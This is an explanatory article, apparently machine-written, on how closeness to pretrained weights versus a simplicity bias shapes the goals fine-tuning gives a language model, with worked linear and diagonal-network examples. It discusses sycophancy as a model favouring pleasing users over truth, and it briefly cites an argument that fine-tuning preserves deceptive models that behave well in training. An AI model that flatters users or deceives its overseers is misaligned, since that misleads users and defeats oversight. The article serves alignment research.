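# Does closeness to the pretrained weights decide which goals fine-tuning instils?

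## What is at issue when fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after a long first round of training, called pretraining. Developers of AI assistants rely on fine-tuning to determine an assistant's aims, such as whether it tries to tell users the truth or to please them. The training examples seldom determine this by themselves, because several aims usually fit the same examples. Something else must explain which aim the finished model shows. One possible explanation is that neural networks generally tend to learn simple solutions. Another is that training tends to end at weights close to those it started from, in which case the outcome depends heavily on the pretrained model.

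### From random numbers to an assistant

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which set how strongly each of the network's small processing units acts on the next. In a language model, the function takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. To train it, developers define a loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad, and compute how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this many times. All the weights together can be pictured as one point in a space with billions of dimensions, and training traces a path through that space from the weights' initial values.

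Pretraining starts from random weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as taking weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

Post-training covers all training after that, and it starts from the final pretrained weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses, and gradient descent raises the probability of those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks answers, or a second network trained to predict human preferences. Each stage starts from the weights the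 previous stage produced, so reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already had some fine-tuning.

### Why the examples leave the goal open

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that tells the truth. Graders reward answers that are both true and pleasing to the user, and in the training set the true answers are exactly the ones that please. An assistant that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to please would both get the full reward. They would differ only later, when a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 (an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025)) and wants to be told that this is right.

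Pleasing is a proxy for truth here. A proxy is a feature or aim that matches the intended one on the training data but can differ from it elsewhere. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is best under both in every situation the training covers. Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would write" fit the labels equally well, but they diverge on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that even flawless grading during training is not enough if the grader would make mistakes somewhere outside the training set and the training method does not favor any of the agents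 that do best in training over the others. Such a method may produce an agent that reports what the grader would believe.

The ambiguity doesn't have to be perfect, either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. In the few mazes where it is elsewhere, the reward favors going to the cheese over going to the corner. But real training ends with a policy that is only roughly optimal, and a mouse that always runs to the corner loses so little reward that training can still produce it. The same would hold for the assistant if one training question in ten thousand had an unwelcome true answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they prove only that the wrong goal is possible, and that they do not model the tendencies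 that would make it likely.

The proof by Friedl and colleagues concerns a method that favours none of the solutions that fit the data, but gradient descent does favour some. Modern training objectives may have infinitely many perfect solutions, as *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) notes, yet training reaches some of them far more readily than others, without any instruction to do so. This tendency is called implicit bias. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it "implicit regularization" and traces it to the algorithm, the initial weights, the way the weights encode the function, and the path that training takes. Theorists became interested in implicit bias because it seemed to explain why huge networks do well on new data, and much of the literature treats it as benign. Zhao warns against reading the term as a guarantee.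 It also covers a bias towards pleasing the user rather than telling the truth.

### What counts as a goal

Here, a model's goal means whichever candidate goal its behavior favors when the candidates would lead it to act differently. This definition leaves aside what a network really wants. To find out whether the assistant's goal is to tell the truth or to please the user, one can ask it questions whose true answers are unwelcome and count how often it gives those answers.

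A model may agree with a false claim because it lacks the correct information, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* examines only cases where the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question. Results may also vary by topic. An assistant might correct users' arithmetic but flatter their political views, in which case it makes more sense to report a rate of sycophancy for each kind of question than to attribute a single goal to the model.

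A more basic, philosophical objection is that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach this conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese is after that piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger. The objection matters less when comparing two named candidate goals on a stated set of cases, because we only need to know which one predicts the behavior better. But it still limits what the comparison establishes. Questions that distinguish telling the truth from pleasing the user will not distinguish "please this user" from "please whoever is grading", so a model could appear to have the first of these goals when it has the second, which would lead to quite different behavior in other cases.

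### Two answers that can disagree

The from-scratch simplicity prior is a preference for simple functions that researchers attribute to networks trained from small random weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) gave untrained networks random weights and recorded the functions they computed. Simple functions, meaning those whose list of outputs a compression program can shorten, appeared vastly more often than complex ones. When these networks are then trained, an enormous number of functions can fit the data (about 2 × 10^19 in one of their small test problems), and a function's probability under random weights predicts well whether training reaches it.

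On this view, the question is which of the assistant's two possible goals is simpler. Pleasing the user is arguably simpler, at least in its crudest form, because "repeat what the user believes" is a short rule, while giving true answers requires knowledge of arithmetic, medicine and other subjects. But Mingard and colleagues also found that the strength of the preference for simplicity depends on how the initial weights are randomly drawn. In one common type of network, a wider spread of initial weights weakened the preference and made the trained networks worse at learning simple targets. Pretrained weights are not randomly drawn, so it is far from clear how much of the result carries over to fine-tuning.

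Proximity bias is the implicit bias toward solutions close to the weights from which training starts. In the simplest models, gradient descent provably ends at the closest solution that fits the data. Someone who expects the same of language models would ask which of the assistant's possible goals requires the least change to the pretrained model. Suppose one base model was trained mostly on textbooks and already tends to follow a question with its correct answer, while another was trained mostly on friendly conversation and tends to follow a stated opinion with agreement. Both are then fine-tuned on the same data, in which the true answer is always the one that pleases the user. If proximity bias determines the outcome, the first may well acquire the goal of telling the truth and the second the goal of pleasing the user. If a fixed preference for simple functions determines it, both should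 end up with the same goal.

One can test between the two answers by changing the pretraining, keeping the fine-tuning data fixed, and checking whether the goal changes. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* suggests that the pretrained starting point matters. According to its summary, fine-tuning may not have the desired effect when the feature it needs is too hard to extract from the pretrained model, though nobody had yet shown that this relation is causal.

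Closeness to the pretrained weights and a preference for simplicity may well both play a part. Pretraining starts from random weights, so a preference for simplicity could shape the base model and, through it, the assistant. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified kind of network, the scale of the initial weights affects whether the outcome of fine-tuning depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

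### Three claims about staying close

People who say a fine-tuned model "stays close" to the pretrained model can mean that its weights moved little, that its outputs changed little, or that it inherited its goal. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

Change in the weights is measured as distance in weight space, while change in the outputs is usually measured by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution over outputs lies from another, averaged over some set of prompts. Either can be small while the other is large. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, moves the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Conversely, the effect of a slight change to weights in an early layer can grow as the signal passes through later layers.

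A fine-tuned model inherits its goal if, where the candidate goals call for different behavior, it favors what the starting model favored, and does so because it started there. Small changes in output do not guarantee this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the ideal result of such training, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A response the starting model would never give therefore keeps a probability of zero, which is a real form of inheritance, but the relative probabilities of the other responses can change.

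Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief one time in ten, and the reward gives endorsements nine times the weight of corrections. After training, the model endorses the belief half the time. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 0.5 nats, but if only one prompt in a thousand is of this kind and nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is about 0.0005. By that measure the outputs have hardly changed, even though the model no longer favors truth on the cases that matter. Conversely, fine-tuning a model to answer in French changes nearly every output but may not affect its honesty.

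In real models, whether a goal looks inherited can depend on which stage of training is taken as the start. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, is the pleasing goal in practice, and many researchers have blamed it on training with human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it on three benchmarks at successive stages of three openly documented models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they would show after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The tendency therefore looks inherited if the start of preference training is taken as the starting point.

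Sycophancy looks less stable when compared with the base model. On a benchmark of social flattery, the three base models scored between 41 and 53 percent, and supervised fine-tuning raised them to between 74 and 84. On a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score in all three. Even where a score stays level, the starting weights may not be the reason. Yang and colleagues also found signs of sycophancy in the training data of the later stages, and data that keep rewarding a habit would preserve it from almost any starting weights. Separating these explanations requires varying the starting weights while holding the data fixed.

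### From functions to goals

The mathematical results on implicit bias concern weights and functions. They can show that training ends at the solution closest to where it started, or at one whose outputs are easy to compress. They do not classify functions as "truthful" or "pleasing", and each of those words covers a vast number of different functions.

Such a theorem supports a conclusion about goals only if goals rank in the same order as the functions that show them. This premise can be called the correspondence assumption. For proximity bias, it means that the nearest solution in weight space also favors whatever the starting model favored. For the simplicity prior, it means that the function that is simpler for the network has the goal with the shorter description.

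This may not hold in general. The 2022 post *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, which explains how to calculate a network's inductive biases when its weights barely move, gives a counterexample to the idea that networks favour simple functions. The rule "say whether the number of ones is odd" fits on one line but is hard for neural networks to learn. The post also acknowledges that its mathematics, which breaks functions into wave-like components, cannot yet express questions such as whether a network is deceptive. On distance, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a departure from the best strategy in weight space can be almost arbitrarily far from the intended goal in terms of human concepts.

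Arguments about AI risk sometimes rely on an unstated assumption that models with nearby weights have the same goal. The essay *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* argues that fine-tuning a deceptive model will produce a deceptive model, meaning one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A proof that fine-tuning ends near its starting weights would support that argument only if the assumption holds, and experiments are needed to test it.

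## Which solution does gradient descent pick when it starts from pretrained weights?

There is a short proof that gradient descent on a linear model ends at the solution nearest to the weights it started from. A linear model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is w·x, where w is the list of weights and x the list of features. When there are more weights than training examples, infinitely many choices of w usually fit the examples exactly, and these are the solutions gradient descent could reach. The same proof applies to a neural network if its weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model. Whether language models meet that condition during fine-tuning is much less certain.

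### Why the nearest solution wins

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give an argument that works for any starting point. Suppose there are N training examples with inputs x₁, ..., x_N and targets y₁, ..., y_N, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient is then

Σ (w·xₙ − yₙ) xₙ,

which is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on that example. A training step subtracts a small multiple of this sum from w. So however many steps training takes, the total change in w is itself a weighted sum of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is the span of the inputs. If some feature is zero in every training example, for instance, its weight never changes.

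Now let w₀ be the starting weights, w* the fitting solution at which training ends, and v any other weights that fit the data. Both w* and v give the right answer on every training example, so their difference, v − w*, gives zero on every one. That makes it perpendicular to each training input, and hence to everything in the span. The change made by training, w* − w₀, lies in the span. The two differences therefore meet at a right angle, and by Pythagoras

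|v − w₀|² = |w* − w₀|² + |v − w*|².

Whichever v one picks, it is farther from the start than w*.

This assumes that training reaches an exact fit. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) shows that it does if no training input is a weighted sum of the others and the steps are small enough, because the error then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction with each step. Computing each gradient from a few random examples, as developers do in practice, does not change the endpoint, because such a gradient is still a weighted sum of training inputs.

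Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, adapt the theorem to fine-tuning. They suppose that one set of weights generated the pretraining labels, that the model learned it perfectly, and that a second set generated the fine-tuning labels. The fine-tuned model then matches the second set within the span of the fine-tuning inputs and keeps its pretrained weights in every direction perpendicular to that span. Its error on new data depends only on how the two sets differ in those directions.

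The theorem requires a loss that reaches its minimum at a finite prediction, as squared error does. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model grows more confident in the right answer. Gunasekar and colleagues recount that when a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, training on such a loss makes the weights grow forever, and their direction approaches one that depends only on the data. If training went on indefinitely, the starting point would therefore stop mattering. Fine-tuning stops long before that, so the theorem may still be a fair guide, but it isn't proven for the loss that language models use.

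### One training example, two starting points

The smallest interesting case has two weights and one example, with input x = (1, 2) and target 6. The weights fit the example if w₁ + 2w₂ = 6, which is a straight line in the plane of possible weights. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so training moves the weights only along that direction, until they reach the line.

From (0, 0), training ends at (1.2, 2.4), which fits the data because 1.2 + 2 × 2.4 = 6. Now suppose that pretraining has left the weights at (3, 0). The model already predicts 3, which is 3 less than the target. Training adds 0.6 × (1, 2) to the weights and ends at (3.6, 1.2), which also fits because 3.6 + 2 × 1.2 = 6. Both models fit the data perfectly, but they make different predictions on new inputs. On (1, 0), the model that started at zero predicts 1.2 and the pretrained one predicts 3.6. On (0, 1), they predict 2.4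 and 1.2.

In the case of the assistant that might learn to please rather than to tell the truth, the output is the score the model gives an answer, the first feature is how pleasing the answer is, and the second is how true it is. The training answer was both pleasing and true. The input (1, 0) is then a pleasing falsehood and (0, 1) an unwelcome truth. The model that started at zero scores the truth twice as high as the falsehood, while the pretrained model scores the falsehood three times as high as the truth. Both models learned from the same example and differed only in their starting weights, so proximity bias determined whether each gave more weight to the proxy or to the intended feature.

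But the correspondence assumption, that the nearest solution favors whatever the starting model favored, can fail even in this two-weight example, where gradient descent provably ends at the nearest solution. Suppose the pretrained weights were (0.5, 0) instead. This model also puts weight only on pleasing. Its output is 5.5 too low, so training adds 1.1 × (1, 2) and ends at (1.6, 2.2), which favors truth. A model that starts at (a, 0) ends up favoring the pleasing falsehood only if a is greater than 1. Below that, the update outweighs the starting preference, because truth was the larger feature in the training example.

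The solution also depends on the scale of the features. If truth were recorded in units twice as large, the same training answer would become (1, 1) and the same unwelcome truth (0, 0.5). Training from zero would then end at (3, 3), which scores the pleasing falsehood at 3 and the unwelcome truth at 1.5, reversing their ranking even though the answers are the same. "Nearest" is always relative to how the model is written down, and a feature with larger values accounts for more of the fit.

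Better data would remove the ambiguity. If the training set also included the pleasing falsehood (1, 0) with a target of 0, only the weights (0, 3) would fit, and gradient descent would reach them from any starting point.

### Where "smallest norm" comes from

In descriptions of implicit bias, gradient descent is often said to find the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the one whose weights are closest to zero. This is the case of the closest-solution theorem where the weights start at zero. In the example, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1.2, 2.4), which has a norm of about 2.7 and is the smallest solution. From (3, 0), it ends at a solution with a norm of about 3.8, because that solution is closer to (3, 0) than the smallest one is.

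When a linear model is trained from zero, we can't tell whether gradient descent prefers small weights, which people sometimes treat as simpler, or weights close to where it started. The two preferences can be told apart only when training starts away from zero, as it does in fine-tuning. The smallest-norm result assumes a start at zero, so it can't be applied directly to a pretrained model.

### From linear models to networks

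A neural network is not linear in its weights, but near any particular setting of the weights it is approximately so. Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ. For small changes,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how steeply the output on x rises with each weight. On the right-hand side, only θ varies, and it enters linearly. The list of slopes now plays the part that the input features played before. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, spell out the consequence: if no training example's list of slopes is a weighted sum of the others', gradient descent on this linearized network ends at the fitting weights closest to θ₀.

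For any input, the trained network's output is then the pretrained output plus a correction, which is a weighted sum of the dot products between that input's list of slopes and those of the training examples. Theorists call this dot product the neural tangent kernel, which gives the kernel regime its name. Fine-tuning doesn't change an input's output at all if its slopes are perpendicular to those of every training example, but the output moves along with a training example's when their slopes point the same way.

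Pretraining therefore influences the result in two ways. It sets the outputs from which the corrections start, like the (3, 0) in the example. It also sets the slopes, and so determines which features are large and which are small, like the choice of units for truth. If a small change in the weights can make the pretrained network rely more on how pleasing an answer is, fine-tuning will tend to make that change even if the starting outputs show no preference for pleasing.

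Jin and Montúfar work out what closeness in the weights means for the function a simple network computes. Their network is very wide, with one hidden layer and a single input, and is trained on squared error after a small adjustment that removes a straight-line trend from the data. Training approximately picks the function that fits the data and whose difference from the starting function has the least curvature, with a weighting that depends on how the initial weights were drawn. Training therefore favours simple changes, and a complicated starting function stays complicated. For example, if the starting function wiggles between two data points, the trained function keeps the wiggle. The theorem assumes random starting weights rather than pretrained ones, so it suggests how fine-tuning might behave but doesn't prove it.

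### What keeps a network in the kernel regime

This holds only while the linear approximation does. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) defines kernel behavior by two conditions: each step must change the output by about the amount the slopes predict, and the slopes must stay about the same as before training. If the slopes change, the network is acquiring new features, and the closest-solution theorem no longer applies as it stands.

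A very wide network can meet both conditions, because tiny changes to a huge number of weights can add up to a large change in the output while leaving the slopes almost unchanged. For randomly initialised networks in the standard setting, the gap between the real network and its linear version shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so a network four times as wide has about half the gap.

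Pretrained weights need a separate argument because pretraining gives them structure that random weights lack. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning shows kernel behavior in the limit of infinite width if the task is "natural" for the pretrained model. A task is natural if a wide enough pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, would already solve it perfectly, so that fine-tuning has little to change. They also assume that, as the model gets wider, its outputs stay bounded and it remains trainable. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, drop the naturalness condition and still prove that the linearization error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. But they study squared error rather than cross-entropy, require very small steps, and scale attention scores differently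 from standard language models. Their theorem guarantees that some width is large enough but doesn't give that width, so it can't show that any particular model is wide enough.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi give a bound that doesn't require infinite width. They look at how strongly the outputs on the training examples respond to changes in the weights, and let β be the strongest response and α the weakest. If these stay within bounds, and the slopes vary little, throughout a large enough region around the starting weights, gradient descent ends at most 4β/α times as far away as the closest solution. This limit is meaningful when β and α are similar, but if β is a hundred times α, it allows a solution four hundred times as far away as the closest one. Adding training examples can increase β/α but not reduce it, and it enlarges the region where the conditions must hold.

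### Do language models fine-tune in this regime?

Malladi and colleagues ran the first broad test on a language model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They phrased each task as a blank to fill, so the model would classify a film review, for example, by completing "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with the solution computed from the pretrained slopes alone.

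The kernel solution, which uses only the slopes at the pretrained weights, came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also passed the paper's tests for kernel behavior. On a sentiment task with 64 examples per label, fine-tuning scored 89.7 percent and the kernel solution 89.2. On a task that asks what type of question a sentence is, the scores were 93.2 and 77.8. The paper tentatively attributes this larger gap to the prompt, which was just a colon and gave the model little idea of what to do. Its theory predicts such a gap, because the pretrained model isn't already close to solving a badly posed task. Without a prompt, gaps that had been about 3 points grew to as much as 16.

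These results support the kernel picture less firmly than "8 of 14" may suggest. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, by their own account, and a task passed the linearity test if the linear model recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The other half could come from the changes that the theorem excludes. A task can also have a good solution in the kernel regime without fine-tuning staying in that regime. The kernel solved news classification well, but fine-tuning on that task with Adam, the optimizer most often used for language models, did not show kernel behavior, apparently because the best results came from larger steps.

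Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernel while fine-tuning two models with billions of weights, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to frozen pretrained weights. The kernel changed in size but barely in direction, with a cosine similarity to its starting value above 0.99. They infer that fine-tuning mainly amplifies directions the model already had. Models trained on extra data chosen using the initial kernel also beat those trained on data chosen by other methods, which is some evidence that the initial slopes predict what training will do.

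A similarity of 0.99 still leaves room for changes that matter. Under the same paper's theorem, it permits a disturbance of about 14 percent relative to the size of the initial kernel. The figure also summarizes the whole kernel, so a large component common to all inputs could hold it near 1 while finer distinctions shifted. The difference between a true answer and a merely pleasing one may well be a fine distinction. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measures the error of the linear approximation directly on three models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and reports values between about 0.0008 and 0.018 on a sentiment task and a coin-flip task. Those errors are small, but both tasks are simple and should be easy for capable models to learn.

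CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is the clearest counterexample. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP models in the usual way, then puts the finished weights into the linear formula. If training had stayed in the kernel regime, the formula would perform about as well as the network. It performs worse, so part of what fine-tuning achieved depends on the network's nonlinearity. Fine-tuning a pretrained model therefore doesn't guarantee the kernel regime. The regime looks most plausible when the pretrained model can nearly do the task already, and it is doubtful that this holds when a base model is turned into an assistant.

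### Adding a penalty on distance

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the training loss equal to λ/2 times the squared distance between the trained weights and their starting values, where λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, they can prove a limit on how far the weights move and how far the network departs from its linear version. Without it, their limit on the distance grows in proportion to training time, so it rules out less as training goes on. They state that their linearity analysis covers only the penalized version.

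They varied λ while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA on two tasks. In CoLA, the model classifies sentences as acceptable English or not, and in SST-2, it classifies texts as positive or negative. Here, distance means how far the trained LoRA weights are from their starting values, and deviation means how far the network's outputs are from those of the linear version.

| Penalty λ | CoLA distance | CoLA deviation | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 deviation | SST-2 accuracy |
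|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values and the network more nearly linear, and accuracy drops little until λ reaches 50. But staying closer doesn't consistently make the network more linear. On SST-2, the run without a penalty moved farthest but deviated less from linearity than the runs with λ at 0.1 or 0.5. The size of the deviations is also hard to judge, because the table doesn't give them as a share of how much fine-tuning changed the outputs. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and OPT-125M, two small models that generate text, but those tests concern whether the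 kernel can predict accuracy before training.

The paper assumes that ordinary fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model, but its experiments give some reason to doubt the strict form of that assumption. On SST-2, the run with λ at 0.5 reached 93.0 percent accuracy at a distance of 0.70, while ordinary training went 3.6 times as far and reached 91.6 percent. On CoLA, a run with λ at 5 did slightly better than ordinary training at less than half the distance. Equally accurate solutions were available much nearer to the start, but training without a penalty ended farther away. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns exact fits to the training data under squared error. These runs used cross-entropy and a variant of Adam, and the accuracies are for held-out examples. The ordinary runs may have traveled farther because they fitted their training data more tightly. But these runs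 don't support the argument that a language model keeps its pretrained goals because gradient descent stops at the first good solution it meets.

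## When a network can learn new features, does it reuse old ones or pick simple ones?

In the simplest networks that can learn new features, fine-tuning mostly reuses features from pretraining, and when those can't fit the data, it adds a small number of new ones. The balance between reusing old features and keeping new ones few depends on how large the starting weights are and how evenly that size is spread across the layers. Unlike linear models, these networks don't always end training at the nearest weights that fit the data, so closeness to the pretrained weights is an imperfect guide to what they inherit.

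### What carries over in a deep linear network

A deep linear network passes its input through several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. The layers multiply together into a single list of coefficients, β, so the network can compute only what a linear model can. But gradient descent adjusts the layers rather than β directly, and this changes which β training reaches.

One might expect fine-tuning to succeed when the weights have only a short way to go. Shachaf and colleagues argue that in deep networks something else matters more. They assume that the network began pretraining with very small, balanced weights, learned the pretraining task perfectly, and then fitted the fine-tuning data exactly. A network with L layers then ends at

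β = (the part that the data fix) + (|β| / |β₀|)^((L−1)/L) × (the part of β₀ that the data leave open),

where β₀ stands for the pretrained coefficients. With one layer the exponent is zero, which gives the closest solution again. With more layers, the inherited part grows or shrinks along with the whole.

In the training example from the linear case, the input is (1, 2) and the target is 6. The first feature is how pleasing an answer is, and the second is how true it is. The pretrained coefficients are (3, 0). The example determines one part of the final coefficients, (1.2, 2.4), but not the part inherited from pretraining, (2.4, −1.2). A linear model keeps the inherited part unchanged and ends at (3.6, 1.2). A two-layer network multiplies it by about 1.17 and ends near (4.0, 1.0). As the number of layers grows, the multiplier approaches 2 and the endpoint approaches (6, 0), which doubles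 the pretrained coefficients and so raises the prediction from 3 to the target of 6.

The size of the pretrained preference hardly matters in a very deep network. Starting from (0.5, 0), the linear model ended at (1.6, 2.2) and favored truth, but a very deep network would again end near (6, 0). The direction of the pretrained coefficients (their proportions) does carry over. Shachaf and colleagues prove that if the new task's coefficients are a positive multiple of the old ones, an infinitely deep network generalizes perfectly after a single example, however large the multiple, while a linear model still makes errors. In their experiments with a seven-layer network, changing the size of the pretraining coefficients did much less harm than changing the size of the target coefficients.

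Distance still has some use as a predictor. Shachaf and colleagues trained one-layer models to tell two handwritten digits apart, then fine-tuned them on a different pair. With 15 training images, the squared distance between the two tasks' coefficients accounted for 68 percent of the variation in accuracy across pairs of tasks. A measure that also included the directions in which the images vary most accounted for 89 percent.

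### How old features get a head start

In a diagonal linear network, each feature's coefficient is the product of two weights used only for that feature, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. This separation makes it easier to see when training reuses an old feature and when it learns a new one than in a deep linear network, where every layer mixes all the features.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyze what happens when such a network starts fine-tuning from pretrained coefficients. They define a layer imbalance μ by setting uᵢ² − vᵢ² = 2μ for every feature. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves this difference unchanged throughout training. On a single training example, each coefficient then changes at the rate

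2√(βᵢ² + μ²) × xᵢ × (target − prediction).

The square-root factor, which is missing in a linear model, makes a feature's coefficient grow faster the larger it already is. From (3, 0) with μ = 0.001, the coefficient for pleasing at first grows 1,500 times as fast as the one for truth, even though truth is the larger feature in the training example. By the time the coefficient for truth has begun to grow, the one for pleasing has already grown enough to fit the data.

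If μ is much larger than the coefficients, the square root is about μ for every feature, the head start disappears, and the network behaves like a linear model. These are the endpoints for the example with target 6:

| Layer imbalance μ | Ends at, from (0, 0) | Ends at, from (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (1.20, 2.40) | (3.60, 1.20) |
| 1 | (0.93, 2.54) | (4.39, 0.80) |
| 0.001 | (0.04, 2.98) | (6.00, 0.00) |

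The top row contains the closest solutions from the linear case. In the lower rows, each network comes to rely on a single feature, and its starting weights determine which one. Without pretraining, the network ends near (0, 3) and scores an unwelcome truth 3 and a pleasing falsehood 0. The pretrained network ends near (6, 0) and scores the falsehood higher.

A weak inherited preference is enough to produce this reversal. With μ = 0.001, a network that starts at (0.5, 0) ends near (5.9, 0.1), and the trained network favors the pleasing falsehood whenever its starting coefficient for pleasing is above about 0.03. In the linear model, that coefficient had to exceed 1.

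Gradient descent starts at coefficients of (0.5, 0) and ends at (5.9, 0.1) because the inherited feature grows much faster than the new one. This is farther from the start than necessary, since the nearest weights that fit the example have coefficients of about (2, 2), so it isn't proximity bias in the literal sense.

### The cost of new, old and reversed features

The result behind these numbers closely resembles the theorem for linear models. Training a linear model changes its weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The same is true of a diagonal network if each coefficient βᵢ is replaced by ½ arcsinh(βᵢ/μ), which is almost linear near zero and flattens out for large values. So if training fits the data exactly, it ends at the solution with the smallest Bregman divergence from the pretrained coefficients, among all solutions that fit.

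A Bregman divergence is a substitute for squared distance that one builds from a bowl-shaped function φ. To compute it, draw the straight line (or plane) that touches φ at the starting point, and measure how far φ rises above it at the endpoint:

D(β, β₀) = φ(β) − φ(β₀) − ∇φ(β₀)·(β − β₀).

If φ is a parabola, the result is proportional to squared distance. For the diagonal network, φ is half the sum of βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/μ) − √(βᵢ² + μ²) over all features. As μ shrinks toward zero, this function, suitably rescaled, turns into the V shape of |βᵢ|, and one can read off the divergence for each feature:

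- A new feature starts at the point of the V, where the touching line is flat, so the cost is |βᵢ|.
- An inherited feature that keeps its sign stays on the arm where it started. The touching line runs along that arm, so the cost is zero however much the coefficient changes.
- An inherited feature that reverses its sign ends on the other arm, and the cost is 2|βᵢ|.

With a target of 6 and no pretraining, the solution (6, 0) has a penalty of 6 and (0, 3) has a penalty of 3, so training ends at (0, 3). When training starts from (3, 0), the solution (6, 0) has no penalty.

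Suppose the target is −6, perhaps because graders have decided to penalize this answer. Starting from (3, 0), the network could fit the example by making the coefficient for pleasing negative, but (−6, 0) has a penalty of 12 and (0, −3) has a penalty of only 3. Training therefore drops the old feature and ends at (0, −3). To turn negative, the old coefficient would first have to shrink until it was about as small as μ, where learning is slowest, and then grow again. A feature that starts at zero only has to grow. The outcome here is unfortunate because the network has stopped rewarding flattery but now penalizes truth.

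This penalty combines reuse with a preference for a narrow kind of simplicity. Among new features, it favors solutions whose coefficients have a small total size, and these usually involve few features. The network without pretraining came to rely on truth because truth had the larger value in the training example and so needed a smaller coefficient, not because telling the truth is a simpler goal. As in the linear case, the result depends on the units, and doubling the unit for truth would make the two features tie.

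The limit also separates old features from new ones too sharply. A pretrained language model probably represents both pleasing and truth to some degree, in which case the penalty would be zero for both and couldn't favor either. Declèves and colleagues find that the sizes of the pretrained coefficients then affect the result through a smaller term in the divergence. Training that starts from (3, 0.1) ends near (5.4, 0.3), while training that starts from (0.1, 3) ends near (0.1, 2.95). When the model already has both features, the result depends heavily on which one pretraining developed more strongly.

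### Why false features can survive

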